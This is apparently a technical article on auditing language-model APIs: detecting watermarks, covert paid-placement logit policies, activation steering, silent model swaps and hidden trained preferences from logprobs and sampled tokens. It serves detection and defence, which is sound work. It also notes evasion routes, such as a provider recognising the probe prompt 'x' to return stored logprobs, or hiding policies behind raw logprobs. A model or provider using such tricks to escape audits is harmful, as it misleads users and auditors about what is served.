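Logprobs can expose a watermark even when it barely changes the text. If the unmodified model gives green tokens a total probability A, adding δ to their logits raises it to e^δ·A / (e^δ·A + 1 − A), according to *Beyond Heuristic Tuning* (2026). With δ = 2, a green share of 50% rises to 88%, but a share of 1% rises only to 7%. When one red token is nearly certain, the model will usually still choose it, but at every step the watermark widens the gap between green and red logits by the full δ.

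Anyone who knows W can even recover the secret list from one full output. If γ is 0.25 and δ is 2, centring leaves a shift of +1.5 on green tokens and −0.5 on red ones. Fitting the output to the subspace removes part of this shift. For a random list in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, however, the fit would typically change each value by only about 0.15, so green and red tokens would remain easy to separate.

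### Paid placement

Camargo uses the same mathematics to describe a hypothetical commercial practice called Probability Placement, in which a provider secretly adjusts the probabilities so that a general-purpose assistant favours a sponsor. The assistant might name the sponsor's product first, pair it with words such as "reliable", or mention only its competitors' disadvantages. Camargo's paper is conceptual and doesn't claim that any major provider does this.

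In Camargo's formula, the provider changes each logit vector ℓ to ℓ + λs. The score s can depend on the text so far, the user and the sponsor's aims, and λ sets the strength of the change. If s always favours the same brand names in the same proportions, the change adds at most one dimension to the space spanned by the logit vectors, even if λ differs between users. Promoting different words in different contexts can add many more dimensions.

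A score from a second language model falls between these cases. Camargo cites DExperts, which combines a model's predictions with those of an "expert" and an "anti-expert" model. If the combination is a weighted sum of the three models' logits, the outputs span a space whose dimension is at most the sum of the three models' widths. Camargo also mentions scores derived from vocabulary projections. If the provider obtains s by multiplying some vector by W, the outputs stay in the original subspace, and only the ellipse test can detect the change.

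A placement policy may apply only to questions about products, so an auditor who tests other topics could miss it. Camargo suggests sending mirrored prompts, such as "Compare Brand A with Brand B" and the reverse, and checking whether a preference for one brand persists.

### Temperature and truncation

Most services also apply ordinary processing to the logits, such as temperature, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. Sampling becomes more predictable when T is below 1. The centred output becomes c/T, which stays in the subspace and preserves the token order, but the ellipse scales by 1/T. In the four-token model, T = 0.5 doubles the logits to 1.2, 1.6, −1.2 and −1.6. Both linear rules still hold, but ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² rises from 1 to 4.

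Finlayson and colleagues note that a constant temperature puts every output at the same distance from the ellipse, so a verifier can still recognise the model. The distance is exactly constant only if the final normalisation has no offset β, because temperature scales β too. Without β, the auditor can invert the last layer to get a vector of length √d/T, and calculate T from it. But the auditor can't tell temperature from a change to the weights, because dividing γ and β by T would produce exactly the same logprobs.

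Top-k truncation keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescales the kept probabilities to sum to one. Rescaling adds the same number to every surviving logprob, so the differences between them do not change. As Finlayson and colleagues explain, truncation does not affect the ellipse test if k is greater than d. The surviving differences are then enough to calculate the hidden state.

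When fewer tokens survive, the ellipse still limits the differences. If only tokens 1 and 2 survive in the four-token model, the auditor learns one number, ℓ₁ − ℓ₂. Since the hidden state has length 1, this difference can't exceed √2, or about 1.41. A reported gap of 1.5 would rule out the unmodified model, but a gap within the limit would prove very little.

### Models that cap their own logits

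An unmodified model can also fail the linear test if its design includes a nonlinear step after W. Gemma 2's soft cap is one example, and the open-weight Gemma 4 family still uses it. A community copy of a Gemma 4 configuration on Hugging Face sets the cap to 30. Not every Gemma model has a cap, since the Gemma library's documentation lists none for Gemma 3 4B. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a 48-layer model with a different cap, 23·σ((z + 5)/7.5), where z is the raw logit and σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1.

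Both caps break the linear relations between logits. Suppose one token's row of W is twice another's, so its raw logit is always twice as large. Gemma's cap turns raw logits of 10 and 20 into 9.65 and 17.48. The second is no longer twice the first, and the discrepancy is far larger than rounding error, so an auditor who ignored the cap could mistake a genuine output for a modified one. Limite's cap is nonlinear even near zero and turns raw logits of 0, 5 and 10 into 15.2, 18.2 and 20.3.

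*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) provides indirect evidence that this curvature matters in practice. It used a linear approximation to predict the largest effect of an intervention on a model's hidden states. The median error was 28% for Gemma 2, compared with 2.1% to 5.6% for models without a cap. The cap accounted for most of the difference.

If the auditor knows W and the cap, they can undo the distortion by searching for the missing log Z. They add each candidate value to the logprobs, reverse the cap and measure the distance from the subspace of W. The correct value should leave almost no residual. The ranking test is simpler because both caps preserve token order, so it works on a capped model without correction, except for ties among logits close to the limit.

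### What outputs can prove about the cause

A logit policy can change a model's output distribution from P to Q by adding log(Q/P) to the logits. According to Camargo's proposition, outputs alone can't distinguish this from a different model that produces Q directly. The policy can produce any Q that gives zero probability to every token that has zero probability under P. A softmax gives every token some probability, so this condition excludes almost no distributions.

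The proposition also assumes that some model can produce Q without a policy. For a single prompt, this is nearly always true if the provider can choose a new W. In the four-token model, changing token 1's row from (1, 0) to (11/6, 0) gives the same logits as the bias of 0.5, because 0.6 × 11/6 = 1.1. Over many prompts, whether the assumption holds depends on the width of the alternative model. Three linearly independent centred outputs from the biased model span three dimensions, but the outputs of a matrix with two columns span at most two.

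A slightly wider model can still imitate a fixed bias perfectly. Its hidden state needs one extra entry, which the offset β holds at 1, and its W needs b as an extra column. Even with unlimited logprobs, an auditor couldn't distinguish this model from the original with a bias. A model would generally need thousands of extra columns to imitate a watermark that uses 10,000 independent lists. Such a model is possible, but an auditor who knows that the provider normally serves a model of width 4,096 would have good reason to suspect a logit policy instead.

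If W is known, an output that clearly lies outside its subspace shows only that the server didn't produce it with just the unmodified last layer and a softmax. The server may have processed the logits, or the provider may have replaced W. *OpenStamp* (2026) changes W to produce a watermark, adding a matrix ΔW to the last layer so that the hidden state selects among L candidate green lists. The method is only approximate, because a linear map can partly activate several lists at once.

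With a LoRA correction of rank L, the new outputs extend outside the old subspace in at most L directions and still span at most d dimensions. A watermark that the server applies after W can make the outputs span more than d dimensions, so counting dimensions can sometimes distinguish the two changes.

Camargo accepts that logprobs and open weights can greatly reduce the ambiguity. To reduce it further, Camargo proposes that secure hardware sign a record of the weights, logit policy and sampler settings in use. The signed record would show which policy the server ran, but not whether that policy was fair.

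### When the server records the logprobs

All the geometric tests in this section require logprobs computed after the logits are changed. By default, vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, returns logprobs computed before any changes. Its current sampler records the raw logprobs if the customer has asked for them, then applies token bans, logit biases, penalties, temperature and truncation, in that order, and samples a token. An earlier version used the processed logits both to compute the returned logprobs and to sample. Operators of the current version can restore that behaviour with the `processed_logprobs` setting.

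Operators can also load their own logit-processing code when the server starts. NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* documents how its Dynamo software registers such code with vLLM. A provider could add a watermark or a paid-placement policy this way. Under the default setting, the returned logprobs would still lie in the original subspace and on the original ellipse.

OpenAI's API evidently worked differently in early 2024, since the methods for recovering full outputs relied on a customer's logit bias changing the returned logprobs. An auditor can check a particular service by halving the temperature. The differences between logprobs will double if the server returns processed values and stay the same if it returns raw ones. This shows which setting the service probably uses, but doesn't prove that the provider's own code runs at the same point.

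When the logprobs are raw, the auditor has to compare them with the tokens the server samples. At temperature 0, the server should always choose the most probable token. In the four-token model, token 2 has the highest raw logprob, but the bias of 0.5 makes the server choose token 1, so one reply exposes the mismatch. vLLM makes this check easy because it records the sampled token's rank alongside its logprob.

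A weaker bias may leave the top token in place, so the auditor has to sample the same prompt repeatedly at temperature 1. The bias of 0.5 makes token 1 appear in 48.2% of samples instead of the reported 36.1%. This difference would reach three standard errors after about 140 samples, while a shift of one percentage point would take about 21,000.

The auditor also has to rule out ordinary settings, since a default top-k limit or repetition penalty would cause a mismatch too. If these are off, and the raw logprobs match the reference model while the samples don't, the change almost certainly comes after the logits. The auditor can then locate the change more precisely than Camargo's proposition suggests, because the API has returned one distribution and sampled from another. This assumes the provider reports the raw logprobs honestly.

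## Tracking log-probabilities over time on 189 API endpoints

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, answered users with an altered system prompt on three occasions in 2025. After a change in the early hours of 14 May, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and restored the old prompt, according to The Decoder (2025). Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, and it attributed the third incident to a bad update.

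A new system prompt changes the logprobs, although no geometric test detects it. An auditor who had recorded Grok's logprobs for a fixed message before 14 May could have compared them with that day's values. The topic of the message would hardly matter, because the system prompt comes before every message. However, the incidents affected Grok on X, and a customer of xAI's API might have seen no change.

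Chauvin and colleagues cite the Grok incidents as a reason to monitor APIs continuously. Their method, logprob tracking, compares the log-probabilities an API returns for one prompt in two periods.

### How logprob tracking works

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token of output. Record the logprobs of the most probable tokens, of which the APIs in their study return between 5 and 20.
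2. Repeat the request N times in each period.
3. List every token that appears in any of the 2N replies. If a reply lacks one of them, fill in the lowest logprob in that reply.
4. Average each token's logprob over each period.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
6. Pool the 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, and recompute S. Repeat this many times. The share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

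Suppose an API returns two logprobs and the auditor makes two calls in each period. Before the suspected change, the replies are A −0.5, B −1.2 and A −0.6, B −1.3. Afterwards they are A −0.5, C −1.4 and A −0.7, B −1.4. The auditor fills in the missing logprobs, using −1.2 and −1.3 for C in the earlier replies and −1.4 for B and C in the later ones. The averages for A, B and C move from −0.55, −1.25 and −1.25 to −0.6, −1.4 and −1.4. The differences are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15, and their average, S, is about 0.12.

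Four replies are too few to tell whether 0.12 is unusual. They can be split into two groups of two in only three ways, so the p-value can't fall below one third. With ten replies from each period, there are more than 90,000 ways to split them into two equal groups.

The filled-in value is the highest the missing logprob could have been. A token that drops far below the cut-off therefore appears to have dropped only to the cut-off, and S understates its fall.

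### Why identical requests give different logprobs

The test is needed because services can return different logprobs for the same prompt, so a difference alone doesn't prove that the model changed. Over two weeks in August 2025, for example, the logprobs that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned for the prompt "x" fluctuated around stable averages.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

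A customer's logprobs vary with other people's traffic. The usual programs for generating text add numbers in an order that depends on the size of the batch of requests, which depends on how many other customers are using the server. Thinking Machines argues that the order is fixed for a given batch, contrary to the common explanation that a graphics processor adds numbers in whatever order its parallel cores finish. Servers may also send successive requests to different types of hardware, which adds further variation.

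Small differences can change the text too. Thinking Machines ran the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 on a large Qwen model and got 80 different completions, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

With software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. But on a smaller model, a test that took 26 seconds with the default software took 42 seconds with the best deterministic version. As long as providers prefer the faster software, an auditor has to average out the noise. If a logprob fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages of ten calls each has a standard deviation of only about 0.045.

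### Model Equality Testing, the alternative based on text

An earlier statistical test uses only the text of completions, so it needs far more data than logprob tracking. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collects completions from an API and a reference model and tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. It compares completions in pairs, counting the positions where both have the same token. If the models differ, completions from the same model should match more often than completions from different models.

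The statistic is the average number of matches within the first set, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the sets. Suppose the reference model answers "the cat" half the time and "the dog" half the time, while the API always answers "the dog". Two reference answers match in 1.5 positions on average, two API answers match in 2, and a reference answer and an API answer match in 1.5. The statistic is 1.5 + 2 − 3 = 0.5, whereas identical models would give 0.

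The statistic sums the squared differences between the two models' probabilities for each token at each position. It can therefore miss a change that affects which words occur together but leaves the probabilities at each position the same. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish every pair of distributions, but they found that it worked better in practice than more complete tests, which need more samples.

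The test used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with about ten 50-token completions per prompt. Its median power to detect quantised and watermarked models was 77.4%, meaning it found a real difference in about three out of four attempts. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps.

In summer 2024, they applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (each one model at one provider) that served Meta's Llama models. They flagged 11, including every Perplexity endpoint they tested, and each audit cost less than $1. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was as far from Meta's published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

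Because Gao and colleagues had the original weights, they could tell that an endpoint differed from Meta's release. Logprob tracking compares an endpoint only with its own past, so it can't detect a provider that has served a quantised model from the first day.

A pass proves little with either method. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models, used Model Equality Testing to flag one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on two sets of difficult questions. The study warns that passing this test doesn't certify faithful service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

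### Results on TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues compared the methods on their TinyChange benchmark. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each:

- 10 with ordinary fine-tuning and 10 with LoRA, using between 1 and 512 training steps on one conversation each
- 22 with some weights set to zero, from about 0.1% of them to all of them, chosen either at random or by size
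- 16 with random noise added to every weight

They compared each variant with its original 1,000 times, and each original with itself 1,000 times. The score is the AUC, the probability that a comparison with a changed model gives a larger test statistic than a comparison with an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. Besides Model Equality Testing, they tried an accuracy test with 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam for language models.

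| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test, input and output | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 28 and 20 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 210,000 and 9,900 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 29,000 and 20,000 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one request per prompt per hour. At that rate, a test with ten requests on each side uses 20 hours of data.

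The intervals for logprob tracking and MMLU overlap, so the difference in overall accuracy is uncertain, but MMLU costs more than 2,000 times as much. Logprob tracking also did much better on the smallest changes. When Chauvin and colleagues removed weights, logprob tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with 1/1,024 of the weights gone, the smallest share in the benchmark. MMLU reached it with 1/16 gone, and Model Equality Testing only with half gone.

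Such a short test can work because a logprob directly gives a probability that an auditor would otherwise have to estimate from thousands of samples. A one-token prompt is also enough because most modifications affect the whole network, and so change the output for nearly every prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts, and the longest, at 33 tokens, beat "x" by only about one percentage point of AUC.

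A provider could evade detection by recognising the prompt "x" and returning stored logprobs for it. Because the choice of prompt makes little difference, an auditor can respond by switching to less conspicuous prompts.

In the benchmark, Chauvin and colleagues mixed their requests with simulated traffic to produce realistic variation between batches, but ran everything on the same type of processor. A commercial service that spreads requests over several types would give noisier logprobs, which would make changes harder to detect.

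TinyChange also covers only changes to weights. It has no steering variant, so the AUC of 0.915 doesn't measure how reliably the method would detect steering. It leaves out hidden prompts and standard quantisation too.

### Why LoRA was hardest to detect

All three methods performed poorly on LoRA fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the changes, which they measured on Qwen2.5 0.5B as the Euclidean distance between the original and fine-tuned weights.

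| Training steps | Distance with LoRA | Distance with full fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | About 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | About 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

They attribute the small distances to LoRA's low rank. A full update with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … has length √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …). They used rank 8, and the best rank-8 approximation of that update keeps only the first eight terms, so it is shorter.

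This can explain only a small part of the gap. The eight largest of m singular values contribute at least 8/m of the sum of squares, so the full update is at most √(m/8) times as long as the approximation. For a matrix with 896 rows, the width of this Qwen model, that factor is less than 11.

Two features of the training probably explain most of the rest. TinyChange applies LoRA only to the attention matrices, while full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA also normally starts with one of its two factors set to zero, so their product grows very slowly at first. This fits the table, where the ratio falls as training continues.

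The benchmark may make LoRA changes look harder to detect than they are in practice. It uses the same learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for both kinds of fine-tuning, whereas developers usually train LoRA with a considerably higher rate. A commercial LoRA update would also typically run for more than 512 single-conversation steps.

### What the field study found

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million responses. At each point in time, they computed S from two adjacent windows of 24 samples. They reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

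These thresholds are much stricter than the benchmark's tests. An S of 1.0 means the logprobs moved by 1.0 on average, and a move of that size multiplies or divides a token's probability by about 2.7. A single training step would presumably cause a far smaller shift, so the study would have missed it. A provider that moved its traffic to a new model gradually over many days might also have stayed below the threshold.

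The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The table shows the total observation time across each provider's endpoints.

| Provider | Endpoints | Total observation, in years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
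| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have shown about six changes, so it is unlikely that they showed none by chance.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues find this notable because users might expect a model with published weights to stay the same. Part of the imbalance arises because most of the endpoints served open-weight models. If xAI, OpenAI and Azure served only closed models in this study and the other providers only open ones, there would still be a large gap between the rates, at about 0.3 changes per endpoint per year for closed models and 1.1 for open ones.

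Nobody confirmed any of the 37 changes. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed cases, the researchers can't tell how many of their alarms were false or how many real changes they missed.

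A real alarm doesn't always mean a new model, either. New graphics processors, drivers or inference software can shift the logprobs, and the test doesn't distinguish these from new weights. At one Chutes endpoint, the tokens' text changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokeniser, the program that converts between text and tokens. The 37 alarms also don't all represent separate events, because two changes on free endpoints also appeared on the paid versions of the same models.

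Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, whatever its cause. Infrastructure can matter to users too. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). But an auditor looking for a deliberate, hidden modification needs further evidence to rule out an ordinary server upgrade.

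### Detecting changes from near-ties

The 2026 paper presents B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), a method that needs no logprobs. It relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie, or very nearly tie, as the most likely next token. At a very low temperature, a tiny change to the model can break the tie and make the model output the same token every time.

For two tokens whose logits differ by g, the probability of the leading token at temperature T is

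p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

When a model chooses between two tokens whose logits differ by 0.01, it picks the higher one 50.25% of the time at a temperature of 1, which is almost impossible to distinguish from a tie. At a temperature of 0.001, it picks that token 99.995% of the time, and a few samples are enough to notice the difference.

The same formula shows why only near-ties work. A small shift in g changes p at the rate p(1 − p)/T, while a single sample has a variance of p(1 − p). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the strength of the signal relative to the noise:

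p(1 − p) / T²

At an exact tie, this ratio equals 1/(4T²), which grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially in the same limit, and the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove this for any number of tied tokens and almost any direction of weight change.

The procedure has two stages:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0. Keep those that produce more than one answer, and sample each of them 50 times as a reference.
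2. Later, send five of these prompts three times each and measure how far the answers have moved from the reference.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding makes close logits equal, and fluctuations between batches then change which token the model outputs. B3IT therefore benefits from the noise that makes logprob tracking harder. If a provider installed the deterministic software that Thinking Machines describes, each prompt would probably give a single answer at temperature 0, and the auditor would have to search at a slightly higher temperature.

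With only three samples per prompt, two tokens that are still exactly tied will produce three identical answers a quarter of the time, which looks like a broken tie. The experiments therefore average over five prompts, and the field study counts only shifts that last.

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on an extended TinyChange with nine models, where it reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The best other method without logprobs, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. Logprob tracking remained slightly better than B3IT overall.

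The $2.20 isn't comparable with the earlier paper's $0.14 for logprob tracking, because the $2.20 covers a complete set of 15 requests every hour and the $0.14 covers only one request. Ten logprob requests an hour would cost about $1.40, so the two methods are close in price.

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs at 131 commercial endpoints from 34 providers. They found at least one at 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts, and at 78% with 2,000 prompts and some extra spending on models that reason before they answer. The search failed completely at two Amazon endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which hide their reasoning, including the first output token.

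They had already sampled 53 endpoints from an earlier selection once a day for 23 days. They counted a change when the average distance from the reference stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. These endpoints were cheaper than GPT-4.1, so hourly monitoring would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

One of the eight changes has independent support, which none of the changes in the logprob study had. According to Together AI's public changelog, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on 29 January 2026. Two more changes, to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, came while Together AI was redirecting that model to a newer version. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two companies may have made a similar swap, but have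 no confirmation. Replacing a model is a far larger change than a step of fine-tuning, so the confirmed case doesn't test the method's sensitivity.

Since B3IT works on sampled tokens, it can catch changes that logprob tracking misses. For example, a bias that the server adds after recording raw logprobs can determine which of two tied tokens is sampled. But the auditor learns very little about the change. A broken tie shows that the order of two logits has shifted, while a list of 20 logprobs also shows which tokens moved and by how much.

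Border inputs are also specific to one model. A prompt that was a border input at one provider had 2.4 times the odds of being one for the same model at another provider, compared with other prompts. For different models, the ratio was only 1.07. An auditor must therefore search for new border inputs for each new model and after each major change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using the same natural-language prompts for every endpoint, which also lets an auditor keep one continuous record across updates.

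## Which log-probability statistics could reveal steering

A steered model's outputs stay in the logit subspace, so an auditor has to measure where they lie within it. Logprob tracking measures how far a few logprobs have moved. With full logprobs and a reference model, an auditor can also find which direction the final hidden state has moved.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on detecting steering from an API's logprobs, so the case for each statistic rests on algebra and on experiments run for other purposes. *Steering Awareness* (2025) and similar work on models that report steering of their own activations rely on the models' answers instead of logprobs.

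### Measuring the displacement

An auditor who has the reference model's weights can proceed as follows:

1. Send the same prompts to the served model and the reference model, and centre the logprobs.
2. For each prompt, subtract the reference output from the served output to get a difference, Δc. Any offset β cancels.
3. Multiply Δc by the pseudoinverse of CW. The result, Δh, is the displacement of the final hidden state.
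4. Average the displacements over all prompts.
5. Make the displacements the columns of a matrix and compute its singular values, which show how many directions the change involves.
6. Multiply the mean displacement by CW to get each token's average change in centred logit. The change promotes the tokens with the largest values.

In the four-token model, steering changed the logits from 0.6, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.8 to 0.8, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.6. It raised the logits of tokens 1 and 4 by 0.2 and lowered those of tokens 2 and 3 by 0.2, so the displacement is (0.2, −0.2).

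Step 3 also removes some noise. If every logprob from a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B had an independent error of 0.05, fitting the output to the subspace would reduce the error to about 0.009 per token. But rounding error from the lower layers reaches the logits through h, so the fit can't remove it. The auditor needs a baseline for this noise, such as the displacements between two unmodified copies running on different hardware.

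If an API returns only the top token's logprob but accepts a logit bias, the auditor can use a formula from Carlini and colleagues. They add a bias B that brings a token to the top, read its new logprob a, and recover the original:

log p = −log(e^(B−a) − e^B + 1)

For an unlikely token, this multiplies any error in a by about 1/(1 − q), where q is the token's probability after the bias. If the bias raises the token's probability to 99%, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.1, which could hide the effect of a weak steering vector. At 50%, the error only doubles.

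### Why late steering leaves a simpler pattern

A vector added after the final normalisation displaces h by the same amount on every prompt, so the matrix of displacements has one nonzero singular value. This case is the easiest to detect with a short list of logprobs. Twenty logprobs give 19 independent logit differences, each of which is a linear equation for Δh. Because Δh is constant, the auditor can combine equations from different prompts. Solving for Δh at a width of 4,096 takes at least 216 prompts, and more in practice because common tokens appear in many of the lists.

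If the provider adds αs just before the normalisation, the rescaling makes the displacement vary. The steered vector is

x̂′ = a·x̂ + b·s

where a is the length of x divided by the length of x + αs, and b is α√d divided by the length of x + αs. Both numbers depend on the prompt.

In the four-token model, steering displaced the normalised residual vector by (0.2, −0.2) when the residual vector was (3, 4). Adding the same steering vector, (1, −1), to (−3, 4) gives (−2, 3), which normalises to about (−0.55, 0.83). Without steering, the normalised vector is (−0.6, 0.8), so the displacement is about (0.05, 0.03), which points in a quite different direction. Subtracting a = 1.39 times the reference vector, (−0.6, 0.8), from the steered one leaves about (0.28, −0.28), a multiple of the steering vector.

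The auditor doesn't know a, but s always lies in the plane that contains x̂ and x̂′. In a model with thousands of dimensions, the planes from two prompts generally meet only in the line along s. The auditor could therefore recover the provider's steering direction from two prompts if the logprobs were exact. If they were noisy, the auditor would look for the line closest to the planes from many prompts.

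A vector added in a middle layer also changes what the later layers compute. This change depends on the prompt, so the resulting displacements spread over many directions. One experiment in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) steers a model between languages at layer 16, using differences between average activations on Wikipedia texts. The experiment sets the strength separately for each input so that the activation lands in a stable region, which suggests that a fixed strength would affect inputs unequally.

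An auditor who looks only at the mean displacement can also miss a real change, because opposite displacements cancel in an average. Braun found that steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way. Opposite displacements don't cancel in the singular values, so the auditor should compute these without first subtracting the mean.

Some methods add the vector at only some positions. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) adds it only at the first few tokens of the prompt. It affects later tokens only through attention, the operation by which a transformer reads earlier positions. At those later tokens, the final residual vector has no αs term, and the whole displacement comes from the layers' reactions.

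### Logprob shifts in a steered GPT-2

Turner and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test. They steered GPT-2 XL by adding the difference between its activations for "weddings" and for a blank space at layer 16. They recorded the logprobs that the steered and unsteered models gave to about 500,000 tokens of web text, and averaged the change for each token that occurred more than 20 times.

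The average changes were roughly normally distributed, except for a heavy positive tail. The logprob of "bride" rose by 1.62 on average, which made the word about five times as probable. "Wedding" rose by 1.03 and "married" by 0.86. The largest fall was 0.37, for "Image". An auditor who saw this list would probably guess the topic, although "OG" and "08" were also among the ten largest increases.

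Steering lowered perplexity by 12.5% on sentences from wedding-related documents and by 0.6% on sentences from other documents. When Turner and colleagues instead put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence and left the model unsteered, perplexity fell by 11% on the wedding-related documents but rose by 13% on the others.

The comparison suggests that an auditor might distinguish steering from a hidden prompt by how much the change damages unrelated text. But the prompt in the comparison was crude, just a stray word at the start of a sentence, and a well-written system prompt for a chat model might do far less damage.

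The size of a shift in the next-token distribution does not reliably indicate its cause. On dozens of prompts, a vector for anger changed GPT-2 XL's distribution less than a random vector of the same length. A statistic that measures only the total shift could therefore be higher for a meaningless disturbance than for deliberate steering.

### How many calls a small shift takes

Suppose a token's logprob varies between calls with a standard deviation of 0.05, and steering shifts it by 0.02. With n independent calls to each model, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/n). For the shift to equal five standard errors,

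n = 2 × (5 × 0.05 / 0.02)² = 312.5

so the auditor needs 313 calls per side. Halving the shift would quadruple this number.

Five standard errors is a sensible threshold when the auditor checks a whole vocabulary. Among 128,256 unchanged tokens, on average about 350 would show shifts beyond three standard errors by chance, but only 0.07 would show shifts beyond five. But a real shift of exactly five standard errors crosses the threshold only half the time. To catch it 98% of the time, the auditor needs about 613 calls per side.

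A permutation test, like the one in logprob tracking, would avoid assuming that the noise is normally distributed. Neither calculation protects against a shift that affects many calls, such as one caused by new server hardware, and more calls would only make that shift clearer.

### Distill to Detect

*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) also compares a suspect model with its base, but turns the difference into text that an auditor can read. The suspect models have a hidden preference trained into their weights, so the experiments don't involve steering.

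To create a suspect model, they gave one copy of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B Instruct a system prompt that told it to name the owl as its favourite animal, or Fanta as its favourite soda. They then trained a second copy, without the system prompt, to match the first copy's probabilities when continuing number sequences. They stopped training when the second copy often expressed the preference when asked directly but almost never mentioned it elsewhere.

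The detection method has three steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the base model and attach a small trainable prefix, which they call a cartridge. It consists of extra vectors at every layer, which the model reads as if 16 more tokens stood before the prompt.
2. Train the prefix until the copy's next-token probabilities resemble the suspect's on 5,000 general instructions that have nothing to do with the preference. The training uses the 50 most probable tokens at each position.
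3. Give the adapted copy to an automated auditor, which questions it without knowing the topic.

The prefix is too small to reproduce every difference between the two models, so it learns the strongest consistent one. The preference is then more overt in the adapted copy than in the suspect model.

Talaei and colleagues ran 30 sessions per model with Petri, an auditing program, and counted how often it identified the right preference. They also tried to match the suspect model by using a LoRA adapter and by retraining the full model. In the rows marked "described", the original system prompt described the owl or Fanta without naming it.

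| Preference and model | Suspect itself | Prefix | LoRA | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owl, Llama | 37% | 70% | 10% | 17% |
| Fanta, Llama | 33% | 100% | 47% | 47% |
| Owl described, Llama | 20% | 100% | 27% | 27% |
| Fanta described, Llama | 30% | 100% | 27% | 27% |
| Owl, Qwen3 4B | 12% | 40% | 7% | 23% |
| Fanta, Qwen3 4B | 8% | 47% | 7% | 3% |

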